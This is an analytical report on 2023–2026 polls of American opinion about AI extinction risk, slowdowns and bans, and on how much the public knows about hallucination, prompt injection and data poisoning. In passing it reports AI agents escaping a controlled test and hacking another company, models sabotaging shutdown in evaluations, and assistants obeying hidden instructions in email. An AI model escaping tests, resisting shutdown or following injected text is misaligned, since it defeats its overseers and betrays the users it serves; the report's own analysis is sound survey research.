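| April 2024 | 15% | ±4.0 points | +0.25 points |
| December 2025 | 24% | ±4.8 points | +0.45 points |
| August 2026 | 34% | ±5.4 points | +1.25 points |

With samples this small, the latest rise could be luck. The standard error of the difference between the last two surveys, which is the typical size of a gap that chance alone would produce, is

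√(0.24 × 0.76 / 300 + 0.34 × 0.66 / 300) ≈ 0.037

or 3.7 points. A rise of 10 points is 2.7 times as large, and chance would produce a gap that wide less than once in a hundred pairs of surveys. The rise is therefore probably real, at least among the kind of people who use Prolific. Its size is much less certain, since anything from about 3 to 17 points would fit the data.

The Observatory also suggested, more tentatively, that awareness was growing faster than in the previous two years, perhaps as fast as after the launch of ChatGPT. The monthly rates in the table support this, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because the December 2025 survey is used to calculate both rates. If that survey's result was slightly low by chance, it made the earlier rise look slower and the later one faster. Allowing for this, the difference between the two rates is only about 1.4 times its standard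 error, so it could easily be due to chance.

Apart from any sampling error, 34% is a poor estimate for the country because Prolific's members are not typical of the public. The trend is more reliable, because the Observatory has recruited from the same website each time, but only if the website's membership has stayed much the same. Chatbots may also have distorted the trend. Almost nobody could have asked one the question in December 2022, but a respondent who did so in 2026 would probably have got back a list that included AI. The author warns that some participants do not take the questions seriously and some contradict themselves, and does not consider 34% very meaningful by itself.

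Readers raised a different objection when the Existential Risk Observatory published its December 2025 results. A person may know the case for worrying about AI and still think three other dangers more likely, or may put AI third while thinking extinction next to impossible. The author accepted both points but doubted that they mattered much, arguing that most people find human extinction almost absurd and very few have three other serious candidates in mind. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives some reason to question this. When 1,128 Americans could choose up to three likely causes of extinction from a list, 55% picked nuclear war, 34% climate change and 26% a pandemic. People choose more readily from a list than from memory, but other dangers evidently compete with AI for the three places. The share naming AI could therefore rise because people worry less about nuclear war,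 even if no one has learned anything about AI.

The author had also tried asking for the probability of extinction. Many respondents gave a number, sometimes a high one, even when they saw no existential risk from AI. The open question is crude, but it measures awareness better. It doesn't measure understanding, since a respondent who writes "robots" after watching a film counts the same as a specialist.

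### The news of summer 2026

According to the Observatory, faster progress in AI and a "rogue AI summer" in the news might explain the latest rise. In July 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company. Neither company knew at first, according to *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. *Politico*, an article in the Russian business newspaper Kommersant, identifies the target as Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models.

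In September, warnings also came from inside the industry. Interia's *Rośnie strach przed sztuczną inteligencją*, a Polish news report, says that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, a scientist at the same company, put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade at more than 10%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then published an essay calling for slower development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported the idea. President Trump called the warnings a hoax.

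The Observatory ran its latest survey after the breach but before the September resignation and essay, which therefore cannot have caused the rise to 34%. The breach may have caused it, but the previous survey was eight months earlier, so the figure may already have risen in the spring.

Most of the large prompted polls came later, when the subject was hard to avoid. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 69% said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. Even if many respondents overstated how closely they had followed the news, a large part of the country had come across the argument.

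### From 27% to 73% in one year

In a poll of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine The Argument, carried out between 29 May and 3 June, 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). This was the lowest of the year's main figures on extinction. The highest was in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, which found that 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival".

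Two more polls had results in between. Public First, a London research firm, questioned 2,064 adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, which adds up to the 63% in most headlines. Interia reports that another 15% saw a very small risk and 7% saw none. ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos polled 2,545 adults from a randomly recruited panel from 9 to 13 October. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, a local station's copy of ABC's report, reports that 33% saw a "high risk" of human extinction.

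Differences in wording explain more of the gap between 27% and 73% than the summer's news does, since the ABC poll was the latest of the four and its figure is close to The Argument's. Someone who thinks AI has a 5% chance of destroying humanity would tell The Argument that extinction is not likely. The same person might well tell Politico that the risk is moderate, because a one-in-twenty chance of everybody dying does not seem "very small", and would tell Quinnipiac that they are concerned, perhaps very concerned. Their answer to ABC would depend on whether they took "high risk" to mean a high probability or a danger too serious to accept. The same opinion would therefore put them in the minority in one poll and the majority in another.

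Pollsters also choose which answers to add together, and this matters as much as the question they ask. The table shows the usual headline figure separately from the share who gave the strongest answers.

| Poll (2026) | What respondents judged | Headline figure | Strongest answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Argument, May–June | Whether extinction because of AI is likely | 27% | 27% ("likely") |
| Politico/Public First, September | How great the risk is that AI destroys humanity | 63% | 37% ("significant" or "almost certain") |
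| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | How concerned they are that AI could threaten human survival | 73% | 38% ("very concerned") |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, October | How great the risk of extinction is | 33% | 33% ("high risk") |

The figures in the last column range from 27% to 38%, although the pollsters used different wording, recruited people in different ways and asked at different times. Some of that agreement must be coincidence, since being very concerned about something is not the same as thinking it likely. Still, a fair summary is that about a third of American adults regarded extinction or something close to it as a serious prospect in 2026, and another quarter to a third were more mildly worried. Quoting only the 73% or only the 27% is misleading.

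News reports made the gap look wider. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* quotes Politico's own summary that 63% of Americans say AI could destroy humanity one day, which is accurate, though the largest group within the 63% had chosen only "moderate". Interia's summary described the same 63% as people who see a serious threat. CBS News did something similar with its own poll of 2,051 adults, which YouGov conducted from 16 to 18 September. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. The headline of Salvanto's video report, *Most Americans think AI will harm humans, CBS News polling shows*, presents that worry as a prediction, although people can worry about harm without expecting it.

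Polls can report the same percentage for very different questions. At least five American poll results in 2026 were 73%, but only one, from Quinnipiac, measured concern about human survival. In ABC's poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems. Reuters/Ipsos polling found in June that 73% were worried about the increased use of AI. In September it found that 73% thought AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society, and that the same share put safe and responsible development ahead of staying in front of other countries.

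Wording also affects how divided the political parties look. The Blaze stressed that equal shares of Trump and Harris voters, 17% each, thought destruction was almost certain. Including those who saw a significant risk raises the shares to 34% of Trump voters and 43% of Harris voters. In ABC's poll, 24% of Republicans and 40% of Democrats saw a high risk of extinction.

### Whether fear has grown

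Comparing different pollsters across years is even riskier than comparing them within a single year. In October 2025, 53% of Americans told YouGov, in a poll for Yahoo, that AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. The Argument's figure of 27% came about eight months later. If these figures showed a trend, belief in a catastrophe would have roughly halved while the Observatory's share rose from 24% towards 34%.

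A better explanation is that some respondents to the Yahoo poll were probably inclined to agree with whatever the pollster put to them. Android Central lists several other forecasts from the same poll, and majorities thought each of them likely, even though the forecasts were very different. For example, 63% thought it likely that people would lose control of AI, and 60% thought it likely that AI would help solve problems such as cancer and climate change. These two forecasts are compatible in principle, but such broad agreement is also what a tendency to agree would produce.

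A comparison with 2023 suggests the opposite trend but is no more reliable. That year, YouGov asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% said very or somewhat concerned. Quinnipiac's 73% is 27 points higher, but Quinnipiac interviewed people by telephone and asked about systems that "could potentially threaten" survival, which is much easier to worry about. Respondents may also react to the word AI itself. In a separate survey, YouGov found only 41% concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, although anyone who fears this from AI should logically fear it from a technology. YouGov asked the two questions at different times, so the wording may not fully explain the difference.

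In 2023, the polling company Roy Morgan and a pressure group, the Campaign for AI Safety, surveyed 1,481 Australians by text message. B&T's *57% Of Aussies Think AI Creates More Problems Than It Solves* reported that 20% said AI posed a risk of human extinction within twenty years, and 80% said it did not. The low figure does not show that Australians were less afraid than Americans, because respondents had to answer yes or no and the question set a deadline. The 80% would include people who feared extinction in 2060 and people who felt uneasy but would not call it a risk. The regional results are even less reliable. The figure for Tasmania was 37%, but the state has about 2% of Australia's population. If Roy Morgan sampled it in proportion, that figure rests on about 30 people and has a margin of error of 17 points.

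Questions that pollsters repeat in the same words show change more reliably, and most of those are about AI in general. Lange and Rozen (2026), in *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out*, reported that worry about the increased use of AI rose only from 68% in 2023 to 73% in June 2026. The share of Quinnipiac respondents who expected AI to do more harm than good in people's daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026 (Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), and was 53% at the end of September. Opinion soured before the summer, and the summer's news did not visibly make it worse.

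For *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed mostly the same people in February–March and June–July 2026. The share expecting AI to have a negative effect on the country over ten years went from 42% to 39%, a change well within the range of chance. Over the same months, opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61%, so the survey could detect a real shift in opinion but found none in the overall view of AI. It ended on 19 July, too early to capture much of the reaction to that month's breach. Reuters/Ipsos polling covered the later weeks and found that the share who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, though with samples of that size a three-point change could be noise.

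General opinion of AI stayed fairly steady in 2026, while the share of respondents naming it as a cause of extinction rose. The news may have given people who already disliked AI a more specific fear. Alternatively, Prolific's members may follow AI more closely than other Americans and have reacted more strongly. A pollster could settle this by asking a random sample the same extinction question before and after such a summer, but none of these polls did. Quinnipiac's March release, for example, contains no result on human survival.

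### Stopping, pausing or slowing down

Americans agree more about the pace of AI development than about its consequences. In a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. The Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* also reports that about eight in ten respondents thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% called a slowdown good and 13% called it bad, while the rest were unsure or did not answer.

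Support for stopping altogether depends on which other options a poll offers. When Politico asked respondents to choose between a pause and continued development, 48% chose the pause, 31% chose continued development, and 22% did not know. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% preferred to slow down. CBS News found that very few people wanted to stop AI completely. These results are consistent if many Americans want something between full speed and a halt, and some of them choose a pause as the closest option when a poll offers nothing in between.

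A politician could also cite polls selectively to support either racing China or putting safety first. Most respondents to a CBS poll thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China. When Reuters/Ipsos made people choose, 73% said safe and responsible development mattered more than staying ahead of the rest of the world, and 23% said the opposite.

People have several reasons to want AI to slow down, so support for a slowdown does not amount to fear of extinction. Jobs are an obvious reason. In the AP-NORC poll, protecting the country's workers drew about as much support as keeping AI under human control. CBS News noted that people who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about it in other respects. The majorities for slowing down are larger and more consistent than any majority for the view that AI will end humanity, partly because people with different worries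 can support a slowdown.

### Fear without priority

In The Argument's poll, only 6% of voters listed AI among their two most important issues. Jain reports that 25% thought human extinction from AI was likely but did not list it among them, which is odd if they really expect extinction.

Those figures imply that, of the 27% of voters who thought extinction likely, only about 7% listed AI, or roughly 2% of all voters. Among everyone else, 5 to 6% listed it (about 4 voters in 73). Rounding makes these estimates rough, but expecting extinction seems to have made hardly any difference to whether a voter treated AI as a priority.

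Jain and a colleague, Kobe Yank-Jacobs, argued that the danger stays theoretical until people see its effects in their own lives, after which opinion can change fast. Jain compared this to abortion, where polls gave little sign of how badly Republicans would suffer until the Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade. Another result from the poll lends this some support. Voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries but made exceptions for software engineering and manufacturing, which are already the most exposed to AI.

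The phrase "don't care" in the article's title is still too strong. A voter who can name only two issues may choose prices and health care but also be frightened of AI. Others may think nothing can be done. In an interview with the Associated Press, Minnesota truck driver Ron Theusch brought up *The Terminator*, a film in which machines try to exterminate people. He said that he could do nothing to control where AI was going. His main concern was that self-driving trucks would take his job.

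Another possible explanation is that many of the 27% do not believe what they told the pollster. Saying that extinction is likely is an easy way to express a general dislike of AI or of the companies that make it. This would explain better than Jain's account why the belief has so little connection with political priorities, since a person who thinks everyone will probably die has a reason to care even if the danger is still theoretical. Both explanations are probably true of different people. The Argument also polled before the July breach and the September warnings, so its 6% may be out of date.

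### Questions about attackers

Most poll questions about extinction from AI do not separate misuse from loss of control. Quinnipiac asked Americans which concerned them more, and 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% chose autonomous AI agents. CBS News asked about each danger separately and also found more concern about misuse. Americans still feared misuse more than autonomous AI two months after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face.

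The ABC poll came closest to asking about a particular technical danger. Respondents rated five possible consequences of AI's growth, and 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, compared with 65% for job losses, 62% for people losing the ability to make their own decisions, 54% for greater inequality and 33% for extinction. Majorities in every party and age group saw a high risk of hacking. "AI hacking" could mean either a criminal using AI to break into a bank or an AI agent breaking in on its own initiative, and the recent news included examples of both.

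In both cases, though, AI is the attacker. None of these pollsters asked whether someone might attack an AI system, for instance through prompt injection or data poisoning. A person could give the most worried answer to every question in these polls without ever having considered that their own AI assistant might follow a stranger's instructions. Annenberg found that 69% expected AI to have a negative effect on personal privacy and data security, but this might refer to companies collecting too much data, criminals stealing it, or someone tricking a chatbot into revealing it.

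## What people know about how AI systems fail and are attacked

Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026) reports that 96% of US adults had heard or read at least a little about AI, and that 48% had heard "a lot", up from 26% in 2022. The share who had heard a lot rose by seven points a year until 2025, then by one point in 2026. Pew dropped a short preamble from the question in 2026, so the slowdown may not be real. The report describes the 96% as people who "know" at least a little about AI, although Pew asked only how much they had heard or read.

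The same survey asked 5,119 adults which technology first came to mind when they thought of AI. Chatbots were the most common answer, at 29%. Another 8% named robots or science fiction, including *The Terminator*, 7% named images and videos, and 6% named generative AI or language models. The internet, search engines and general complaints about AI drew 3% or 4% each. AI agents were not among the answers that reached 3%, although most of the damage from prompt injection comes through them. About half of adults did not use chatbots, so they had little chance to learn from experience how AI fails.

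### What AI can already do

People appear to know less when they are tested than when they are asked how familiar they are with a topic. Pew Research Center (2023) gave 5,101 adults nine questions on digital topics, including cybersecurity and AI. The median score was five, and only 4% got all nine right. The quiz is now old and treated security and AI as separate topics.

A more recent quiz appears in Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. The 2,000 adults surveyed said whether AI already had each of 16 abilities, would gain it within some number of years or would never have it. Many knew that AI can recommend films and translate correctly. Just under half knew that it can deceive people, and fewer knew that it can act to prevent its own shutdown.

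AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) notes that the evidence of advanced models sabotaging shutdown instructions comes from controlled evaluations. Someone whose chatbot has never resisted anything could therefore reasonably give the answer scored as wrong on the shutdown question. A correct answer shows only that a person knows AI can behave this way, not that they understand why training might produce such behaviour.

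The quiz put 24% of respondents in a "high" knowledge group (12 or more right answers), 61% in a "moderate" group (8 to 11) and 15% in a "low" group. These labels are generous. If each question comes down to whether AI can already do something, a person who tossed a coin 16 times would average eight right answers. The chance of landing in each group by tossing coins is

P(8 to 11 right) = (12,870 + 11,440 + 8,008 + 4,368) / 65,536 ≈ 56%

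P(12 or more right) = 2,517 / 65,536 ≈ 4%

where 65,536 is the number of ways that 16 tosses can fall. Respondents did much better than this, since six times as many reached the high group, but a "moderate" score is weak evidence that any one person knows much.

Bryson Gillette's summary describes Americans' knowledge of AI as "broad, but not deep", based mainly on how respondents described themselves. Most claimed a basic understanding or a working knowledge, and few called themselves advanced or expert. These self-descriptions matched quiz scores only loosely. In the high-scoring group, 80% chose "basic" or "working", compared with 59% in the low-scoring group, where only 13% said they had no knowledge.

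### Invented answers

The failure the public knows best is *hallucination*, in which a language model produces false or made-up information that sounds plausible. For *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Eom, Mackey and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025. Their questionnaire included eight statements about hallucination, of which three were about the respondents' own experience and five can be scored as true or false.

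| Statement | Correct response | Right | Neither agreed nor disagreed | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A definitive answer from AI might still be wrong | Agree | 74% | 20% | 5% |
| AI connected to the internet will never make things up | Disagree | 68% | 24% | 9% |
| AI may give a wrong answer when asked for a fact | Agree | 66% | 25% | 9% |
| With a well-written prompt, AI will always tell the truth | Disagree | 51% | 31% | 18% |
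| AI only makes things up when someone uses it in a bad way | Disagree | 49% | 36% | 15% |

The wording made the answers easier to guess. Both true statements contain a cautious word ("may" or "might"), while all three false ones contain an absolute word ("always", "never" or "only"). Anyone used to taking tests could have scored five out of five by rejecting only the statements with absolute words. The figures for the true statements may also include people who tend to agree with any statement.

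Even with that help, only about half of respondents gave the right answer to the last two statements, which concern causes. A language model produces likely text, which may be false, so it can make errors even when an honest user asks a clear question. Many respondents knew that AI makes mistakes but were unsure whether the user was to blame. People who believe that only careless or dishonest users get false answers have little reason to check the answers they get themselves.

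Fifty-three percent of respondents said they had seen AI give a wrong answer that sounded real, while 47% had heard people say that AI can "hallucinate" or make things up, and 40% said they knew what the expression meant. A survey that used only the word "hallucinate" would have missed some of the people who recognise the problem.

### What people think of when something might go wrong

In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) at Carnegie Mellon University asked 960 Americans to think of AI mistakes themselves, which shows more than asking whether they agree that AI makes mistakes. The researchers started from a catalogue of *failure modes*, which are recurring ways in which an AI system, or its use, goes wrong. They chose 12 and wrote two short stories for each, many based on reported incidents.

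Most of the stories involve an imaginary chatbot called Waso, so that opinions about a real product would not affect the answers. Each participant read one story, chosen at random, in one of two formats. In the shorter format, a participant might read only that they were cooking for a friend with a nut allergy and had asked Waso for nut-free recipes. They then described something that could go wrong and a possible consequence, and said how likely each was. The longer format also included the failure, such as Waso suggesting a recipe that includes a cereal containing nuts, without giving a warning. These participants rated how likely such an event was and described what might follow. Only the shorter format, which about half the sample saw, shows which failures people think of on their own.

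Eight specialists in responsible AI checked the stories, four to each story. Each specialist chose the failure modes that best explained the story, then read the researchers' explanation and said whether they agreed. At least three of the four accepted the explanation for 21 of the 24 stories. The team discussed the other three and moved two to different failure modes. For another four stories, most of the specialists had initially picked a failure mode that the researchers had not intended, and the team recorded it as a plausible alternative. Because the specialists could not always agree on what a story illustrated, marking participants wrong for missing the intended failure would have been unfair, so Li and colleagues sorted the answers by the failure they described.

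Participants most often named poor or unsatisfactory output, such as robotic or long-winded writing (27.8% of answers to the shorter format), and hallucination (26.7%). Each failure mode had two of the 24 stories, so if participants had named exactly the failure behind each story, hallucination would have appeared in about 8% of answers, roughly a third of the actual rate.

Participants rarely mentioned malicious use, or developers' problematic collection and use of data, although both are common in reported incidents. Few mentioned that companies are unclear about what their models can and cannot do. Li and colleagues suggest that people notice failures in a chatbot's answers but overlook those that arise earlier, when a company gathers data or decides how to release a product. People who did not use generative AI were more likely to mention data collection, and one called the technology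 a product of theft and plagiarism. Objections to how companies build AI may partly explain why these people avoid it.

If this explanation is right and people learn about failures from odd-looking answers, they will learn little about a prompt injection that leaves the answer looking normal. The survey does not test this, and its design made participants less likely to mention malicious use. Most stories asked them to imagine themselves as the user, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that people may not readily think of themselves as the source of harm. Only about 20 people read each story in each format. If none of them mentioned a certain failure, as many as 14% of similar people might still do so, because at that rate a group of 20 would have about a 5% chance of not mentioning it (0.86^20 ≈ 0.05).

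Participants seldom thought of misuse by people themselves, but when risks were described to them, they generally rated misuse as more likely than technical faults. Every participant who read about students having Waso write their essays thought it very likely, while only one person said the same of a chatbot summarising an article in gibberish.

An earlier survey by Tolsdorf and colleagues found that people thought most risks from chatbots were unlikely, except for unhelpful answers and misinformation. Participants in the Carnegie Mellon survey thought nearly everything was likely. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to their concrete stories, which are easier to imagine than abstract risks. Part of the difference may arise because people asked to think of something that could go wrong usually choose something likely. But participants who read about a failure chosen by the researchers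 also gave high ratings, so the stories probably did make a difference.

Participants' ideas about harm depended on the situation more than on the type of failure. Two of the stories illustrate the same fault, a lapse in common sense. When Waso says that no African country's name begins with K, participants worried about false beliefs and lost trust, but in the nut allergy story they worried about injury. They often foresaw the same harm whether or not they had read about the failure, which suggests that the words "allergic to nuts" were enough to raise the concern. This kind of caution is useful for recipes but does not transfer easily to other tasks. Someone who distrusts a chatbot's recipe because a mistake could kill a guest has no similar reason to distrust its summary of an email, unless they know how text written by a stranger can affect the chatbot.

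Before reading a story, participants explained their general opinion of AI, and these answers showed even less awareness of failures. When describing AI's abilities, 55% wrote only positive things and 15% mentioned hallucination. One participant called AI unbiased and based on facts. When describing its impact, 43% wrote only positive things, while 13% mentioned job losses, 12% the environment and 10% a loss of creativity or critical thinking. People thus mention harms they have heard debated when asked a broad question, and injuries, lost money and trouble at work when given a specific situation. Neither result is the "true" level of awareness, and which matters more depends on whether people are voting on AI or using it.

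These participants knew AI better than the general public does. The researchers recruited them through Prolific with an advertisement about generative AI, and 93% used at least one generative AI tool. Among the participants, 85% had used ChatGPT, compared with 34% of American adults in a Pew survey that Li and colleagues cite. More than half of the users called themselves proficient. Judging by the non-users' answers, a sample of the whole population would probably have mentioned hallucination less often and perhaps data collection more often. Some participants may have had a chatbot write their answers, despite the researchers' precautions.

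The survey barely covers attacks on AI systems, because Li and colleagues left out one relevant item from their catalogue, a lack of robustness against adversarial prompts. They considered it redundant because it overlapped with malicious use and the failure of safety guardrails. This is a fair argument about jailbreaks, which get past the guardrails. One story describes a jailbreak without using the word, when players of an AI story game swap strategies for making it produce sexual content it should not write. The argument is much weaker for prompt injection, which can succeed without the model doing anything it was trained to refuse, since forwarding a message or changing a file may be part of its normal work. The two stories about malicious use don't cover prompt injection either, because they describe people using Waso to write conspiracy theories and fake news, not anyone interfering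 with Waso itself.

### How people imagine a chatbot works

To understand why a chatbot obeys a sentence in an email, people need a roughly accurate idea of how it produces its answers. Early interview studies found that many users lacked one. Zhang and colleagues (2024), not the team that tested Taiwanese teachers, found that some ChatGPT users assumed it worked like a search engine. These users also did not understand *memorisation*, which is when a model can repeat passages from its training data, including personal details. *Beyond PII* (Wang, Taft and colleagues, 2025) summarises this study and a survey by Malki and colleagues, in which many users were mistaken about what happens when they delete their data or opt out of having a company train models on it. The interview studies involved too few people to show how common such misunderstandings are.

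*How do people think AI works?* (2026) describes an August 2025 survey of 2,301 American adults by the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research, with answers weighted to match the population. When asked what happens when someone puts a question to a tool like ChatGPT, about 45% said that it looks up an exact answer in a database, and 21% said that it follows a script of prewritten responses. About two thirds therefore chose an explanation that is wrong for a language model, which composes its answer piece by piece.

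The database answer has some basis, because many chatbots now search the web or a company's files before replying, and users see them do it. The mistake is to think that the program only fetches a complete, stored reply. Respondents also had to choose from a list, and some who had never considered the matter probably picked the option that seemed most familiar.

People who misunderstand chatbots in different ways will be surprised by different failures and attacks. Someone who thinks a chatbot looks up answers in a database could easily understand one form of data poisoning, in which an attacker changes an entry and so changes the answer. The same person would have trouble understanding prompt injection, because they wouldn't expect a program to obey instructions in a document it looks up. Someone who thinks a chatbot follows a fixed script might assume it can do only what its makers planned,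 and so wouldn't expect it to hallucinate or be hijacked. No published survey appears to have tested whether people's ideas of how a chatbot works predict which attacks they can explain, but such a study would need only a few questions.

In CNTI's *Where Information Comes From*, a study of how people in the United States and India find information, interviewees talked about what chatbots "know", "understand" or "think" because they had no clear vocabulary for how the programs handle information. CNTI, a research centre concerned with news and technology, considers this language inaccurate, but the language alone is weak evidence of misunderstanding. Engineers also say that a model "reads" a file, in the same way that people say a thermostat "thinks" the room is cold. To find out whether people misunderstand, an interviewer would have to ask what they mean by the word, for instance by asking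 whether a chatbot that "reads" an email can tell who wrote each part.

People are also divided on how independent these systems are. Eom and colleagues asked whether generative AI can only do what humans tell it to do, and 42% agreed, 33% disagreed and 25% did neither. The statement has no single correct answer, because an assistant that follows a hidden instruction in an email is doing what a human told it to do, though not the human it works for, while an agent that breaks out of a test may be doing something nobody asked for. In the same survey, only 26% agreed that generative AI can distinguish true from false.

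Wang and colleagues tested one practical consequence of people's poor mental picture of AI. A language model can infer facts about people that they never state. Mentioning a restaurant may reveal a writer's city, and workplace jargon may reveal an occupation. The researchers showed 240 Americans short texts, each of which allowed a model to infer one of eight attributes, including age, income and place of birth. Participants rated how likely it was that a model could infer each attribute. They then learned which one it could infer and tried to rewrite the text to hide it.

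The scoring had to deal with the possibility that a suspicious person would say "likely" to everything. For each text, a participant's score was

½ × (T + N / 7)

where T is 1 if the participant spotted the attribute that the text gave away and 0 otherwise, and N is the number of the other seven attributes that the participant correctly judged safe. Saying "likely" to all eight gives ½ × (1 + 0) = 0.5. Saying "unlikely" to all eight gives ½ × (0 + 1), which is also 0.5. Only someone who can tell the cases apart scores well, and participants did only a little better than chance.

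Their rewriting was not much better, and prevented the inference in 28% of cases. The most common approach, paraphrase, was also the least effective. Participants who made their texts vaguer or more ambiguous had more success. In an invented example, "I left school the year the Berlin Wall fell" gives away the writer's age, and so does the paraphrase "The Wall came down just as I finished school", but "I left school a long time ago" would reveal less. ChatGPT did better than the participants on the same task, while Rescriber, a specialised privacy tool, did worse.

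Inexperience cannot explain these results, since about three quarters of the participants had at least a four-year degree and 78% used chatbots several times a week or more. The texts were artificial comments, which may have been harder to judge than participants' own messages. Even so, participants had evidently not learned from regular use what a model can infer from a few sentences. Many seem to have treated it as a program that matches words, and so assumed that changing the words would be enough.

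### Prompt injection and other attacks

No survey appears to have asked the general public to explain prompt injection or to pick it out from several descriptions, and the published AI literacy tests don't cover it either. It is therefore unclear how many people understand it. The nearest study, *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025), asked regular users in Britain about risky things they did with chatbots.

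The closest surveys provide equally little evidence about other attacks. None of the 24 stories by Li and colleagues involves an attacker who corrupts training data, an image altered to fool a model, or a program that changes its own code. One of their failure modes, poor data quality, covers data "polluted" with bad information, but its two stories are about racist stereotypes and a chatbot that changes a female executive's pronouns to male ones. A participant who recognised the problem would have been thinking of bias that developers failed to remove, not of sabotage. The five true-or-false statements from Eom and colleagues concern errors that occur without an attacker.

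Indirect evidence suggests that few people could explain a prompt injection. Most respondents in the Searchlight poll misunderstood how a chatbot produces an answer, and about half of those in the Wisconsin survey did not reject the idea that AI makes things up only because people use it badly. Among participants who mostly used AI, malicious use seldom came to mind. Someone with all these misconceptions could still understand, in everyday terms, that a stranger can hide instructions in the mail an AI assistant reads. Any percentage for public ignorance of prompt injection would be a guess until researchers ask people about it.

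### Self-improving AI and support for bans

There is more survey evidence on AI that improves itself, but nearly all of it measures opinion. In the survey for the Future of Life Institute, 59% of respondents said that expert-level AI "improving without human permission" would be a good reason not to develop it, and 64% said the same about superhuman AI improving beyond human intervention.

Respondents had just read what these terms meant. They were told that superhuman AI could improve its own capabilities and design better AI systems, and that many researchers expected a rapid transition from expert-level to superhuman AI, perhaps within weeks, because the systems could speed up their own improvement. The answers therefore show how people react to a short explanation of recursive self-improvement, not how many had already heard of it. Bryson Gillette found that few respondents thought expert-level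 AI would quickly lead to superhuman AI, which suggests that they did not simply accept what they read.

Respondents also may not have distinguished self-improvement clearly from other dangers. The survey listed six risks of expert-level AI, including mass unemployment, military surveillance and the concentration of wealth, and between 59% and 64% of respondents called each one a good reason not to develop the technology. For six further risks, of superhuman AI, the range was 61% to 66%. Many people may have applied a general view of advanced AI to every item, which would explain why the results were so similar. The answer scale was also confusing, because it ran from "very good" to "very bad" reasons not to develop AI. Between a fifth and a quarter chose "bad", and some of them may have meant that the risk was bad rather than the reason.

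The Sentience Institute, which studies attitudes to nonhuman minds, asked 1,099 Americans when they expected AGI, human-level AI and superintelligence to emerge in *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023). It deliberately left all three terms undefined to get reactions to the words without imposing researchers' definitions. This avoids teaching respondents during the interview, but it makes their dates hard to interpret. Someone who thinks AGI means a very good chatbot may give the same year as someone who thinks it means a machine that can run a laboratory. A pollster could learn more by asking respondents to define each term before they give a date.

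In the institute's main survey, Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS), 63% supported a ban on AI smarter than humans in 2023. This is often the closest available figure for support for a ban on self-improving AI, but the two bans would cover different things. Developers could in principle build an AI system smarter than people that never altered itself or designed a successor. AI also already helps to build better AI under human direction, which a ban on smarter-than-human systems would not affect. The 2023 supplement by Pauketat and colleagues covers bans on sentient AI, AI-enhanced humans and human-robot hybrids, but not a ban on self-improving AI.

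Published support for such bans also depends on whether researchers count people with no opinion. Pauketat and colleagues calculated agreement with many of their statements only among respondents who had an opinion. If 50 people out of 100 support a ban, 25 oppose it and 25 are unsure, this method gives 67% support instead of 50%. The method is reasonable for describing opinion among people who have formed one. But it excludes respondents who might have said they did not know enough to judge, and they are among the most interesting respondents for a study of understanding.

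Support for a ban can also change a great deal without people learning anything new. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely voters about a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, to last until research proved them safe. When the alternative was no regulation, 63% chose the ban, compared with 21% when the alternative was mandatory safety standards. The same people answered both questions, so the 42-point gap comes entirely from the alternative offered. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% thought superhuman AI should wait until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. In the full results, 30% said "never", so just over half of that majority wanted conditions rather than a permanent ban.

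The most popular proposal in the AI Policy Institute's poll was that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch. Of those asked, 86% agreed, 6% disagreed and 9% were unsure. The question did not specify how the switch would work, so people could agree with the proposal while having different ideas of what it meant. Researchers discuss at least three kinds of control: restricting the specialised chips that AI needs, withdrawing access to a model or limiting what it can do, and cutting the power or network connection of a data centre. A voter who imagines a plug in a wall is thinking of the last of these, which would stop a model running in one building but not a copy running somewhere else. A pollster would have to ask what the switch should turn off to find out whether voters understand the difference.

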